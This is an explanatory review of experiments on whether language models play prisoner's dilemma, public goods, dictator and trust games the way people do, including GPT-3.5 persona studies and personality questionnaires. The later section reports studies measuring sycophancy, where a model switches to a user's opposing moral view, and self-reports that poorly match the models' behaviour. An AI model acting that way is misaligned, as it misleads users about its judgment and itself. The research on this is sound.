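# Do language models play social dilemmas the way people do? Human regularities, assigned characters and the limits of what models learn from text

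## The games, what people do in them, and what it means to reproduce it

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by acting selfishly, but everyone is worse off if all of them do. Shared fishing grounds and climate agreements are examples. For decades economists and psychologists have studied such dilemmas with small games that volunteers play for real money, and they have written a great deal about the results. Large language models learn from much of that writing, so a model can often describe how people behave in a given game. It may or may not behave that way when it plays. Because a game's instructions are text, researchers can test this by giving a model roughly what a human participant would read and comparing its choices with people's.

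### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's decision. The four possible payoffs to a player are: T for defecting against a cooperator (the "temptation"), R when both cooperate, P when both defect, and S for cooperating against a defector (the "sucker's payoff"). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S (Phelps and Russell, 2024, *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*). Common values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With these values, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both defect, each earns 1, when each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

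When the same pair plays repeatedly, theorists add the condition 2R > T + S. Without it, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. With the values above, two rounds of mutual cooperation earn each player 6, while exploiting once and being exploited once earns 5, so the condition holds. Repetition also allows strategies that depend on earlier rounds, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move. Researchers usually summarize play with the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player cooperates.

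The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In the version that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used, each of four players receives 20 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool pays 0.4 points to each of the four, whoever put it there. A player's earnings are therefore

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

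| What happens | This player earns | Each of the other three earns |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute everything | 32 | 32 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 |
| This player keeps everything, the others contribute everything | 44 | 24 |
| This player contributes everything, the others keep everything | 8 | 28 |

A player who contributes a point gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole gets 1.6. The player's interest conflicts with the group's whenever a contributed point returns less than 1 to the player and more than 1 to the group. A player who cares only about money contributes nothing, which economists call free-riding. Four such players end up with 20 points each, when they could have had 32 each by contributing everything.

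The other three games concern sharing and trust between two people. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to another, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the proposed division, and then neither gets anything. In the trust game, the first player may send some of an initial sum to the second, the experimenter multiplies the amount sent (usually by three), and the second player decides how much to send back.

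### What people do

If all players cared only about money and expected the same of everyone else, they would defect, contribute nothing, give nothing, and send nothing. An ultimatum proposer would offer the smallest possible sum, and the responder would accept it. Repeating a game for a known, fixed number of rounds would not change this. Everyone would defect in the last round because no later round remains in which cooperation could be rewarded. Since cooperating in the second-to-last round could not change that, everyone would defect there too, and the same logic applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

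People depart from all of these predictions in consistent directions. A behavioural regularity is a pattern that recurs across many such experiments, and a human benchmark is a published number or distribution that researchers compare a model against.

The standard reference for the dictator game is Engel's meta-analysis, *Dictator games* (2011). *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) takes its benchmarks for this and other games from meta-analyses, and puts average giving at 28 percent of the sum. Zhang and Ortmann re-examined Engel's data in 2014 and found that most of the results held up, but that people give less if the rules also let them take money from the other person.

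Offers are higher when the other side can refuse. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40.4 percent on average and responders rejected 16.2 percent of offers. They describe the common interpretation that responders would rather lose money than accept unfair treatment, and that proposers are motivated by both a taste for fairness and a fear of rejection. In the dictator game, where recipients can't refuse, offers drop from about 40 to about 28 percent, which suggests that part of the generosity in ultimatum offers comes from fear of rejection.

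Results from individual experiments vary widely around those averages. Among the experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues cite, 21 participants in Peru offered 26 percent on average and 11 in Japan offered 51 percent. Moving from the smallest stakes in the data to the largest, relative to national income per head, lowers the offered share by less than six percentage points. The meta-analysis excludes experiments with hypothetical money, which is normally all that a model plays for, so the comparison between models and people is inexact.

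The trust game has the largest body of evidence. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Bin Tareaf's benchmarks are that senders send half of their money and receivers return 37 percent of what is available to them. At those rates, a sender who starts with 10 sends 5, the receiver gets 15 and returns 5.55, and the sender finishes with 10.55, roughly breaking even. Johnson and Mislin also found that people send significantly different amounts when they face a simulated partner, which matters for experiments where the partner is a program.

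People cooperate in about 37 percent of one-shot prisoner's dilemma games, according to meta-analyses cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). In games with a known number of rounds, cooperation declines, typically to between 10 and 20 percent in the final round, which is still well above the zero that backward induction predicts.

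Public goods contributions start near half of the endowment and fall over the rounds. Bin Tareaf uses "near half" as the first-round benchmark, but other figures are lower. *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) reports a ten-round experiment in Zurich in which players contributed an average of 8 of their 20 tokens, or 40 percent, in the first round. Affonso cites an average of 37.7 percent for public goods games in general. A model could be close to one of these figures and some way from another, so a study's choice of benchmark matters. The decline is much less open to dispute. In the Zurich experiment, contributions fell in all six sessions, and a straight line fitted to the data runs from roughly 7.7 tokens in the first round to 2 in the tenth.

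### Why contributions fall

In a 1988 experiment by James Andreoni, cooperation resumed after the game restarted. Fischbacher and Gächter point out that this result is awkward for one natural explanation of declining contributions, which is that players gradually learn that free-riding pays. Players who had simply learned to free-ride would have had no reason to start contributing again.

A better explanation is conditional cooperation, cooperating more when others have cooperated and less when they have not. Fischbacher and colleagues measured it directly in 2001. They asked 44 students to fill in a table stating how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution of the other three players, from 0 to 20. The table then determined the actual contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so careless answers could cost money. The students played only once, so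 nobody could build a reputation.

Half of the students (22) wrote tables in which their own contribution rose with that of the others. Thirteen wrote zero in every row. Six wrote contributions that rose with those of the others up to about 10 tokens and then fell. Of the 22 conditional cooperators, only four matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less. Fischbacher and colleagues called this a self-serving bias and expected it to make contributions "spiral downwards" over repeated play.

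The effect can be strong. Suppose that everyone in a group contributes 80 percent of the group's average from the previous round, and that the first-round average is 0.50 of the endowment. The average then falls to 0.40 in the second round, 0.32 in the third and 0.26 in the fourth. By the tenth round it is about 0.07 (0.50 × 0.8⁹). Contributions fall this far even though nobody is a free-rider and everyone follows the same mildly stingy rule throughout.

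The 80 percent is an illustration, but Fischbacher and Gächter measured actual values. They had 140 students fill in the same kind of table and also play ten rounds in groups that changed every round. In each round, the students stated how much they expected the others to give. This time 55 percent were conditional cooperators and 23 percent were free-riders. The average table was close to a straight line, with people giving 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 times the others' average contribution. If people had applied that formula to what others gave on average in the previous round, contributions would have dropped from 8 tokens to 4.4 and then 2.8, much faster than they did.

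In live play, people contributed more than their tables implied. Their contributions followed a mixture of 0.24 times what their own table implied and 0.67 times what they expected others to contribute, minus about half a token. For someone with the average table, this is about 77 percent of the expected contribution minus a quarter of a token, close to the round figure of 80 percent. Expectations also lagged behind events, because people gave more weight to what they had expected in the previous round than to what they had just seen, and this slowed the decline in contributions.

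Fischbacher and Gächter then used simulations to separate the possible causes of the decline. When simulated players contributed exactly what they expected others to contribute, contributions stayed at the starting level, even when expectations formed in the way the researchers had measured. For contributions to decline, people must give slightly less than they expect from others. This can happen without free-riders, although they do exist. Chaudhuri (2010), in *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments*, surveys later experiments and also reports that many participants contribute in line with what they believe the group will contribute.

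### What would count as reproducing it

The falling curve therefore results from a rule that people apply to each other. A model might produce the curve without following the rule, or follow the rule but start at the wrong level. A model can be said to "reproduce human behaviour" if it matches the human average, the spread of human choices, how choices change over time, how people respond to a partner, or how they respond to new payoffs. Studies of language models differ a good deal in which of these they test.

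Matching average human behavior is the easiest standard to check and the least demanding. A program that offers 40 percent in every ultimatum game meets it. The most widely cited benchmark for this game can only be used to check averages, because Oosterbeek and colleagues had only the mean offer from each study. They say they would have liked information on how offers varied within studies.

Individual averages in the ten Zurich rounds varied widely, from 0 to 20 tokens, and 14 percent of the participants gave nothing in any round. Four identical players who each contribute 8 tokens would match the human mean but not this variation. A distributional match, which requires agreement with the spread as well as the average, is therefore a stricter standard. For this reason, some benchmarks are whole distributions, including the one for the 11–20 money request game, in which players ask for a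 sum between 11 and 20 and earn a bonus for asking for exactly one less than their opponent.

Much of the variation in human play comes from differences between people. In Zurich, people whose tables were more generous also tended to contribute more in live play, with a correlation of about 0.4. A hundred answers from one model to the same prompt vary because its output is sampled at random. They could match the human distribution without containing anything that corresponds to a person who consistently free-rides.

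Measuring change over time requires data from each round, in order. A player who contributes 38 percent of the endowment in every round matches the overall average that Affonso cites almost exactly but shows none of the decline in contributions. Bin Tareaf makes the general point that the central findings of this experimental literature are distributions and trajectories, which single numbers summarise poorly.

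A model that reproduces the downward curve may still not respond to its partners as people do. It could lower its contributions each round because that is the usual pattern in public goods experiments, even in a group where everyone else contributes everything, whereas a conditional cooperator would keep contributing. Researchers can test this by controlling the partner, for instance by pairing the model with programs that always cooperate, always defect or play tit-for-tat. Overall cooperation rates can hide the difference, because against a partner who cooperates half of the time, a player who copies the partner's last move and a player who tosses a coin both cooperate in about half of the rounds.

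An altered-payoff test changes the rewards in a familiar game so that they no longer favor the well-known human result. Suppose the pool in the public goods game returned 1.2 points to each player per point contributed, instead of 0.4. Someone who contributed all 20 points would get 24 back even if nobody else contributed, so there would be no reason to keep them. The instructions would look almost the same, but the dilemma would be gone. A player who understood the incentives would contribute everything, while one who was repeating the familiar result would start by contributing about half and give less over time.

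Such a test is good at detecting when a model is repeating learned answers, but less good at showing that it behaves like people. Researchers have seldom run the altered version with human participants, and people do not follow incentives perfectly either. A model that always makes the most profitable choice passes the test but may still imitate people poorly.

A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, it can respond to its partner much as people do but be far too generous on average, or it can match people in the first round and get every later round wrong.

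### How a language model comes to make a move

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers run huge amounts of text through it and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. To generate text, the program picks the next word or piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. When the temperature is near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely option, and most of the variation between repeated answers disappears.

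At this stage, a move in a game is a continuation of text like any other. The rules of a prisoner's dilemma would probably precede an argument for defecting in a textbook, a mixture of choices in a report of an experiment, and cooperation in a story about two loyal friends. The training text contains all three, and predicting it well does not determine which one a model will produce when asked to play.

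Instruction tuning follows this first stage and trains a model to follow requests and act as an assistant. Phelps and Russell describe one widespread method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human labellers' judgements steer the model towards acceptable answers. The labellers judge whether a reply is helpful and appropriate, not whether an average participant in a Zurich laboratory would have contributed 8 tokens. Some explanations of why models play differently from people, despite having learned how people behave, start from this stage.

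The prompt can influence play more directly. It can describe a persona, which is a character the model is asked to play. In an experiment by John Horton that Phelps and Russell discuss, the description of the self-interested persona was one sentence, "You only care about your own payoff". The sentence becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it shifts the probabilities of what follows without any retraining.

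Assigning a model a persona also changes the standard of success. A model that gives nothing in the dictator game is 28 percentage points below the human average, but if it was told to be selfish, it has played the part correctly.

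## GPT-3.5 asked to be altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish

Horton's self-interested persona specifies a goal, so the model has little more to do than arithmetic. He based his test on dictator games that Charness and Rabin ran with people in 2002. In one of them, as Phelps and Russell describe it, the dictator can take 600 and leave the other player 300, or take 500 and leave 700. A player who cares only about their own payoff picks the first option. Horton also used a persona that cared only about the total payoff and one that cared only about fairness. Both should pick the second option, which has the larger total (1,200 against 900) and the smaller gap between players (200 against 300). The personas had the expected effects in newer versions of GPT-3 but made no difference in older ones.

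Phelps and Russell set a harder task for GPT-3.5, the model behind the ChatGPT that OpenAI released in late 2022. They described a kind of person, such as a ruthless trader or a compassionate social worker, without saying how that person would play. The model had to infer the person's goal, then choose a move in each round based on that goal and what the partner had done so far. A first version of the work appeared as *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behaviour in Large Language Models Using Experimental Economics* (2023), and a journal published a much larger one in 2025. The figures below come from the larger experiment unless otherwise noted.

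### The experiment

Phelps and Russell used 15 role prompts, three for each of five groups. GPT-4 had written many of them for the 2023 version.

| Group | The beginning of one of its role prompts |
|---|---|
| Altruistic | "You are a selfless philanthropist dedicated to improving the lives of others" |
| Cooperative | "You are a community organizer who believes in the power of collective action" |
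| Competitive | "You are a fiercely competitive athlete, driven by the desire to win" |
| Selfish | "You are a shrewd businessperson who excels at identifying opportunities for personal profit" |
| Control | "You are a helpful assistant." |

The other two control prompts were "You are a participant in a psychology experiment" and a blank.

Phelps and Russell left payoffs out of all the prompts so that they could reuse the same characters in other games. As a result, some of the characters are vague. One of the altruistic characters is an environmentalist devoted to the planet, and it isn't obvious that this devotion extends to a business partner. The ruthless equities trader in the competitive group "prioritizes personal gain", which would suit the selfish group just as well.

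The rules of the game followed the role description. GPT-3.5 would make investment choices for six rounds with a partner, described as a person waiting in the next room. It was instructed to earn as much money as possible and to make decisions consistent with its role. The partner was actually a short program. Each player earned $5 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned $7 and the cooperator earned nothing (T = 7, R = 5, P = 3, S = 0). After each round, the program reported the partner's choice and both players' earnings.

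Every character met four partners. One always cooperated and one always defected. The other two played tit-for-tat, one opening with cooperation and the other with defection.

In the dictator game, the character decided once how much of $4 to give away, in whole dollars. The instructions included the line "the object is to earn money for yourself", even for the selfless philanthropist. Phelps and Russell accepted the contradiction because they wanted the role to be the only difference between the groups.

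Language models can react to details of a prompt that carry no meaning, so the researchers varied those details at random. They changed the text to capitals or lower case, called the partner "he", "she" or "they", and labelled the two choices with colours, number words or numerals. They also varied which choice came first and which label meant cooperation, and asked for an explanation of each move in only some of the games. They drew 30 random combinations for each of the 15 role prompts, which gave 450 simulated participants. Each participant played every partner three times at each of two temperatures on each of three versions of GPT-3.5, from March, June and November 2023. That makes 72 games per participant and 32,400 in all.

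In the 2024 preprint, Phelps and Russell give three replications in one place and four in another, and their discussion mentions a dilemma of only two rounds. The journal version has three replications and six rounds, and the total of 32,400 requires three replications.

About a tenth of those games are missing from the analysis because the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer. The missing games made up roughly 4 percent of the cooperative group, 14 percent of the competitive group and 15 percent of the control group. If GPT-3.5 was more likely to refuse when the role called for something unpleasant, the competitive average could be somewhat too high or too low, and readers can't tell which from the published figures.

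### How much each group cooperated

| Group | Prisoner's dilemma, mean cooperation rate | Prisoner's dilemma, median | Dictator game, mean share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The groups rank in the same sensible order in both games. GPT-3.5 could clearly associate a selfless philanthropist with giving and a ruthless trader with keeping. In the dilemma, though, the groups overlap a great deal. The standard deviation within each group is at least 0.37, larger than the 0.33 gap between the most and least cooperative groups.

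The dictator game results are much clearer. Selfish and competitive characters gave almost nothing. Nearly all the donations in the experiment were either nothing or $2, an even split, and at least half of the altruistic characters' donations were exactly $2. The typical altruistic character therefore gave no more than a fair-minded person would, which may be why the altruistic and cooperative groups did not differ significantly in this game.

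Phelps and Russell judge that the characters' overall generosity roughly matches that of human dictators. That average depends on how many selfish and altruistic characters the experimenters included, so it doesn't mean much. The control group is a fairer comparison, and its 18 percent is ten points below the human average of 28 percent. The money was imaginary. Phelps and Russell cite a trust-game experiment by Johnson and Obradovich in which an earlier GPT-3.5 model showed more trust when the stakes were hypothetical than when its winnings were donated to OpenAI. Real stakes might therefore have lowered these figures too.

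Phelps and Russell had written down ten hypotheses. Three held, four held in part, and three failed.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Every group differs from the control group | Partly: in the dilemma, the control group played much like the cooperative one |
| Altruistic characters cooperate most | Partly: true in the dilemma, no clear lead in the dictator game |
| Cooperative characters cooperate more than selfish and competitive ones | Held |
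| Cooperation is higher in the repeated game than in the one-shot game | Held |
| The three versions of GPT-3.5 behave alike | Failed |
| Altruistic characters cooperate at a high rate with every partner | Partly: only in the November version |
| Selfish characters cooperate minimally with every partner | Failed |
| Cooperative characters cooperate more with partners that open with cooperation than with a tit-for-tat partner that opens with defection | Held |
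| Cooperative characters cooperate more with tit-for-tat partners than with a constant defector | Failed for the tit-for-tat partner that opens with defection |
| Competitive characters cooperate little with every partner, but more than selfish ones | Partly: little with every partner in two of three versions, and less than selfish ones |

The result about repeated games is weaker than it looks because it compares the share of money a character gave away with the share of rounds in which it cooperated. The two games also differ in their rules and payoffs, so the gap can't be attributed to repetition.

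### Whether the characters responded to their partners

Phelps and Russell expected the cooperative characters to play roughly tit-for-tat. An average can't confirm that, as a short calculation that is not in their paper shows. The player in this calculation opens with cooperation (C), follows tit-for-tat exactly and plays six rounds with each of the four partners.

| Partner | The tit-for-tat player's moves | Rounds of cooperation |
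|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | C C C C C C | 6 |
| Tit-for-tat, opens with cooperation | C C C C C C | 6 |
| Always defects | C D D D D D | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat, opens with defection | C D C D C D | 3 |

In the last row, each player copies what the other did a round earlier, so they take turns defecting. Altogether, the player cooperates in 16 of 24 rounds, or 0.67. The cooperative characters' average of 0.62 is close to this, but random play could produce the same average, so a better test is how cooperation varied from partner to partner.

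Phelps and Russell report those comparisons as odds ratios. The odds of cooperating are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting, so a character that cooperates 80 percent of the time has odds of 4. Each value in the next table is the odds of cooperating with the constant defector divided by the odds of cooperating with the constant cooperator. A value of 1 means the partner made no difference, and lower values mean the characters cooperated less with the defector than with the cooperator.

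| Group | March version | June version | November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Cooperative | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Control | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Selfish | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Competitive | 1.14 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

The cooperative characters responded strongly to their partners. With the June version's odds ratio of 0.16, a character that cooperated with the constant cooperator 80 percent of the time would cooperate with the constant defector 39 percent of the time. The cooperative characters also cooperated about equally often with the constant cooperator and the tit-for-tat partner that opens with cooperation, as a tit-for-tat player would.

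The cooperative characters went wrong with the two partners that open with defection. An exact tit-for-tat player cooperates once with the constant defector and three times with the tit-for-tat partner, an odds ratio of 0.2. The cooperative characters' ratios were 0.92, 0.91 and 0.91 in the three versions, none significantly different from 1. In effect, they did not distinguish a partner who would never cooperate from one who would start cooperating once they did. With the second kind of partner, a player who cooperates from the first round on earns $5 in every later round.

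Phelps and Russell interpret the results as showing that the characters were more forgiving of constant defectors than expected. But forgiveness alone would not remove the difference between cooperation with a constant defector and with the tit-for-tat partner. Suppose a quite forgiving player opens with cooperation, then cooperates 90 percent of the time after a cooperative move and 40 percent of the time after a defection. That player would still cooperate in 50 percent of rounds with the constant defector and 74 percent with the tit-for-tat partner. It looks more as if the partner's opening move determined most of the characters' later choices, but the published figures are averages over whole games, so they can't confirm this.

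The control group showed the same pattern with slightly smaller effects, and Phelps and Russell suggest that conditional reciprocity may be the default behaviour of GPT models in social dilemmas. Conditional reciprocity was also the most common type among the students in the Fischbacher experiments, but those students mostly adjusted their contributions step by step to what others gave, while GPT-3.5 seems to have responded more crudely.

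A true altruist would keep cooperating even when exploited, so it counts against the altruistic characters if they respond to what their partner does. In the March and June versions they cooperated clearly less with defectors. In the November version they cooperated at least 75 percent of the time with every partner, which is much closer to the description. Phelps and Russell report no significant difference for that version between the constant defector and the constant cooperator, but this depends on their strict cutoff of p < 0.0001, which they chose because the sample was so large. The comparison came out at p = 0.0002. The November ratio of 0.58 is well above June's 0.19 but not very far above March's 0.46.

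They attribute the improvement to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they describe as the main difference between the versions. Three releases of a closed model are weak evidence for that, because OpenAI may have changed other things too.

The 2023 version of the experiment produced almost the opposite result. In *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behaviour in Large Language Models Using Experimental Economics*, the selfish and competitive characters practically never cooperated with partners that opened with cooperation, but cooperated in 28 to 30 percent of rounds with partners that opened with defection. Characters with mixed motives, such as a pragmatic manager, cooperated in 39 percent of rounds with the first kind of partner and 65 percent with the second. The helpful assistant cooperated in 44 percent of rounds with the constant cooperator and 59 percent with the constant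 defector. The exception was the participant in a psychology experiment, who played much as people do, cooperating in 93 percent of rounds with the constant cooperator and 32 percent with the constant defector. The paper concluded at the time that GPT-3.5 had some knowledge of how people behave in these games but had trouble generalising it.

That reversal disappeared in the larger experiment. The researchers had randomised the wording, started reporting earnings after every round, asked for explanations in some games, and run several versions of the model. Any of these changes could be responsible. The 2023 version of the study had used a single wording, in which "project green" always meant cooperation. The reversal's disappearance is a good reason to distrust conclusions about strategy that come from one fixed prompt.

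### What a selfish player should do

The selfish characters cooperated more than the competitive ones in all three versions. This fits Phelps and Russell's informal conjectures that competitive characters would defect nearly always, to keep the partner's earnings down, while selfish ones would sometimes cooperate to gain the partner's trust and then exploit it. In their formal hypotheses, however, they predicted the opposite order, with minimal cooperation from selfish characters and slightly more from competitive ones.

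For a competitive player, who aims to finish ahead of the partner, always defecting is fairly clearly the right strategy. Defecting leads to 7 against the partner's 0 or 3 against 3, while cooperating leads to 5 against 5 or 0 against 7. Cooperation therefore never puts a player ahead within a round, and a player who always defects can never fall behind. The competitive characters nevertheless cooperated in about a third of their decisions.

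Selfishness is harder to define. One could calculate how a player would act if they cared only about their own earnings and knew how each partner would behave, but the paper does not include this calculation either.

| Partner | Most profitable play over six rounds | Earnings | Earnings from always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always defect | $42 | $42 |
| Always defects | Always defect | $18 | $18 |
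| Tit-for-tat, opens with cooperation | Cooperate five times, then defect | $32 | $22 |
| Tit-for-tat, opens with defection | Cooperate five times, then defect | $27 | $18 |

This perfectly selfish player cooperates in 10 of 24 rounds, or 0.42, and the selfish characters averaged 0.41. Once again the averages nearly match but the patterns across partners differ. The player in the table cooperates far more with the tit-for-tat partner that opens with defection than with the constant cooperator. The selfish characters did the reverse in the March and June versions, and showed no significant difference in the November version. In the June version they cooperated more with the tit-for-tat partner that opens with cooperation than with the constant cooperator, as a clever exploiter would. But the competitive characters did the same, more strongly, so this strategy was hardly specific to selfish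 characters.

A real player doesn't know the partner's strategy in advance. Someone who expects the partner to reason by backward induction should defect in every round, and someone who expects a reciprocator should cooperate until near the end. Both can be entirely selfish. Phelps and Russell raise a related caution, citing a review of repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which Dal Bó and Fréchette found that strategic concerns affected people's play more reliably than personality traits such as altruism. The prediction that a selfish character will defect whatever happens is therefore a guess about how selfish people play, and it may be wrong when GPT-3.5 departs from it.

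The dictator game doesn't have this problem, because the other player makes no move. GPT-3.5's choices fitted the selfish and competitive descriptions best in this game.

### The model and the character it plays

Phelps and Russell distinguish the model, which is the program OpenAI trained, from the character it plays, which they call a simulacrum and which exists only during one conversation. They argue that the model has no original character underneath the assigned ones, and that even the familiar helpful assistant usually depends on hidden text at the start of a chat. In their view, a character can have wants during the chat even if the model has none of its own. They say they are studying the character more than the "mind" of ChatGPT or what ChatGPT might reveal about people.

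On this view, a result such as 0.34 for the competitive group describes some characters that GPT-3.5 can produce, not how competitive GPT-3.5 itself is. The same applies to the control group, whose "default" behaviour is an average over three particular prompts. In the 2023 experiment, two of those prompts had led to very different play.

Phelps and Russell compare the random variations in formatting among their 450 participants to differences of age or intelligence among human volunteers. Participants in the same group differed only in which of three similar role descriptions they had and in details such as capital letters and the order of the choices. In the paper's statistical model, the log-odds of cooperating vary within a group with a standard deviation of 0.99, so moving up by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 2.7. These differences could therefore shift play about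 as much as giving GPT-3.5 a competitive role instead of a control prompt, which divides the odds by about 2.3 in the statistical model's baseline case.

Replacing the word "investment" in the instructions with "donation", or leaving it out, also had modest but significant effects in a small extra study that Phelps and Russell ran at a reviewer's suggestion.

Because a new conversation contains no trace of earlier ones, Phelps and Russell could put the same philanthropist through dozens of games without any carry-over, which is impossible with a human volunteer. But they had no human group to compare the philanthropist with, since real participants are not purely altruistic or selfish and human benchmarks come from ordinary mixtures of people. For a comparison, they suggest prompting people to play as slightly different versions of themselves. They mention an experiment by Tan and Forgas,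 who put dictator-game players into a happy or a sad mood and found differences in how they played.

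## Personality questionnaires compared with what models do

Phelps and Russell ran thousands of games to learn how their characters played. Psychologists measure personality mostly with questionnaires, in which people rate how well a series of statements describes them, and a language model can fill in the same forms. If these self-reports predicted play, a few dozen questions, rather than thousands of games, would be enough to find out which models or characters cooperate.

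Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether models' self-reports predict their behaviour. They also asked when in training a stable reported personality appears, and whether a persona changes a model's behaviour as well as its self-reports. They used two standard questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory scores openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness (roughly, warmth and consideration for others) and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and unstable moods). The Self-Regulation Questionnaire covers self-control and the pursuit of goals.

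### What instruction tuning does to the answers

Han and colleagues gave the questionnaires to six small open models, testing both the base version, which is trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned version of each. They asked each version every question 27 times, varying the temperature and the background instructions.

The tuned versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Their answers also varied significantly less from run to run on every trait except agreeableness. The size of this drop is unclear because the paper gives it as 40 to 45 percent in the introduction and 60 to 66 percent in a figure caption.

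The tuned models' traits also correlated with one another more like people's do. People who report strong self-regulation tend to be conscientious and low in neuroticism. In the tuned models, self-regulation rose with conscientiousness, openness, agreeableness and extraversion, and fell with neuroticism. In the base models, only the links with conscientiousness and agreeableness were reliable.

Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, gave the Big Five Inventory to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 20 times each. On a scale from 1 to 5, all three models scored higher than people on agreeableness (4.2 to 4.3, against a human average of 3.66) and lower on neuroticism (about 2, against 3.04). Sakai and colleagues suggest that the models lean towards socially desirable answers. They also note that the models'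 scores vary much less than people's, but this compares repeated answers from a single model with answers from many different people.

### Whether the answers predict behaviour

Han and colleagues tested whether these descriptions were accurate by giving 12 instruction-tuned models, the six small ones and six large ones, tasks adapted from psychology.

| Measure | What the model does | What raises the score |
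|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them | Turning over more cards |
| Social bias | Matches names typical of two social groups with good and bad attributes | Favouring one group |
| Honesty about its knowledge | Answers factual questions and states its confidence | Confidence that doesn't match accuracy |
| Self-consistency | Reviews its answers and states its confidence again | A change in confidence |
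| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing view | Switching to the user's view |

Research on people gave an expected direction for most combinations of trait and task. For example, extraverted people take more risks, and people with strong self-regulation stereotype less. In the models, about 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance at the usual threshold. Of these significant links, 52 percent ran in the human direction, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The models' self-reports therefore seem to have had some connection with their behaviour, but it was about as likely to run opposite to the human pattern as to match it.

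Some of the large models did better. Counting all links, significant or not, 64 percent went in the expected direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3-235B, against 43 to 50 percent for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Self-reports may become more accurate as models grow, but only Qwen3's result was clearly above chance, and the result for Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model, was not. If all 12 models were at chance, there would still be about a one in four probability that at least one would have a 95 percent confidence interval entirely above chance (1 − 0.975¹² = 0.26).

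The method also has a weakness that affects all 12 results. Studies of people test whether agreeable people behave differently from disagreeable ones, but Han and colleagues compared each model with itself, across 27 runs that differed only in temperature, background instructions and random sampling. The questionnaire and the task took place in separate conversations. A model with a perfectly stable personality would give the same answers every time, leaving no differences to correlate. Instruction tuning makes models' answers more stable, so it makes this kind of test harder to pass.

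The persona experiment avoids the problem by creating a difference deliberately. Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, then tested whether questionnaire scores or behaviour predicted whether the persona was present. In the main result, a rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 (β = 3.95, where β is the logarithm of that multiplier). The same rise in sycophancy, the behavioural measure, multiplied the odds by 1.03 (β = 0.03, p = 0.67), which is no detectable effect. A persona with strong self-regulation likewise changed the self-reports but not risk-taking.

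The effect on sycophancy varied across the three ways Han and colleagues wrote the persona. Coefficients ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and significance from none to p < 0.001. Even 0.32 is small beside the effect on self-reports. Sycophancy is also an imperfect sign of agreeableness, since a considerate person can politely stick to a moral opinion.

The effect may also have been weak because the models were already about as agreeable as they could be, and Han and colleagues only prompted them to be more agreeable. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) reports this kind of ceiling effect in teams of models working together, where prompts for high agreeableness changed little but prompts for low agreeableness had large effects.

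### What personality predicts in people

None of these tasks is a social dilemma. The human standard of comparison is also low, because personality only weakly predicts what people do in games. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) pooled 770 studies that related 51 traits to behaviour in six kinds of game. A correlation of 1 would mean that a trait predicted behaviour perfectly, and 0 that it was no help. Across all the games, correlations ranged from −0.18 for sadism to 0.26 for social value orientation, which is a person's preference for how to divide money between themselves and others. Researchers measure that preference with hypothetical choices that closely resemble the games, so even 0.26 somewhat overstates how well personality predicts behaviour.

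The figure was 0.12 for agreeableness, 0.03 for self-control, and about zero for conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism. Honesty-humility, which belongs to a rival system with six traits instead of five, had the highest figure of the broad traits, at 0.20. Both honesty-humility and agreeableness mattered more in some games than in others.

| Behaviour | Agreeableness | Honesty-humility |
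|---|---|---|
| Giving in the dictator game | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Returning money in the trust game | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Cooperating in social dilemmas | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Sending money in the trust game | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Offering money in the ultimatum game | 0.08 | 0.09 |
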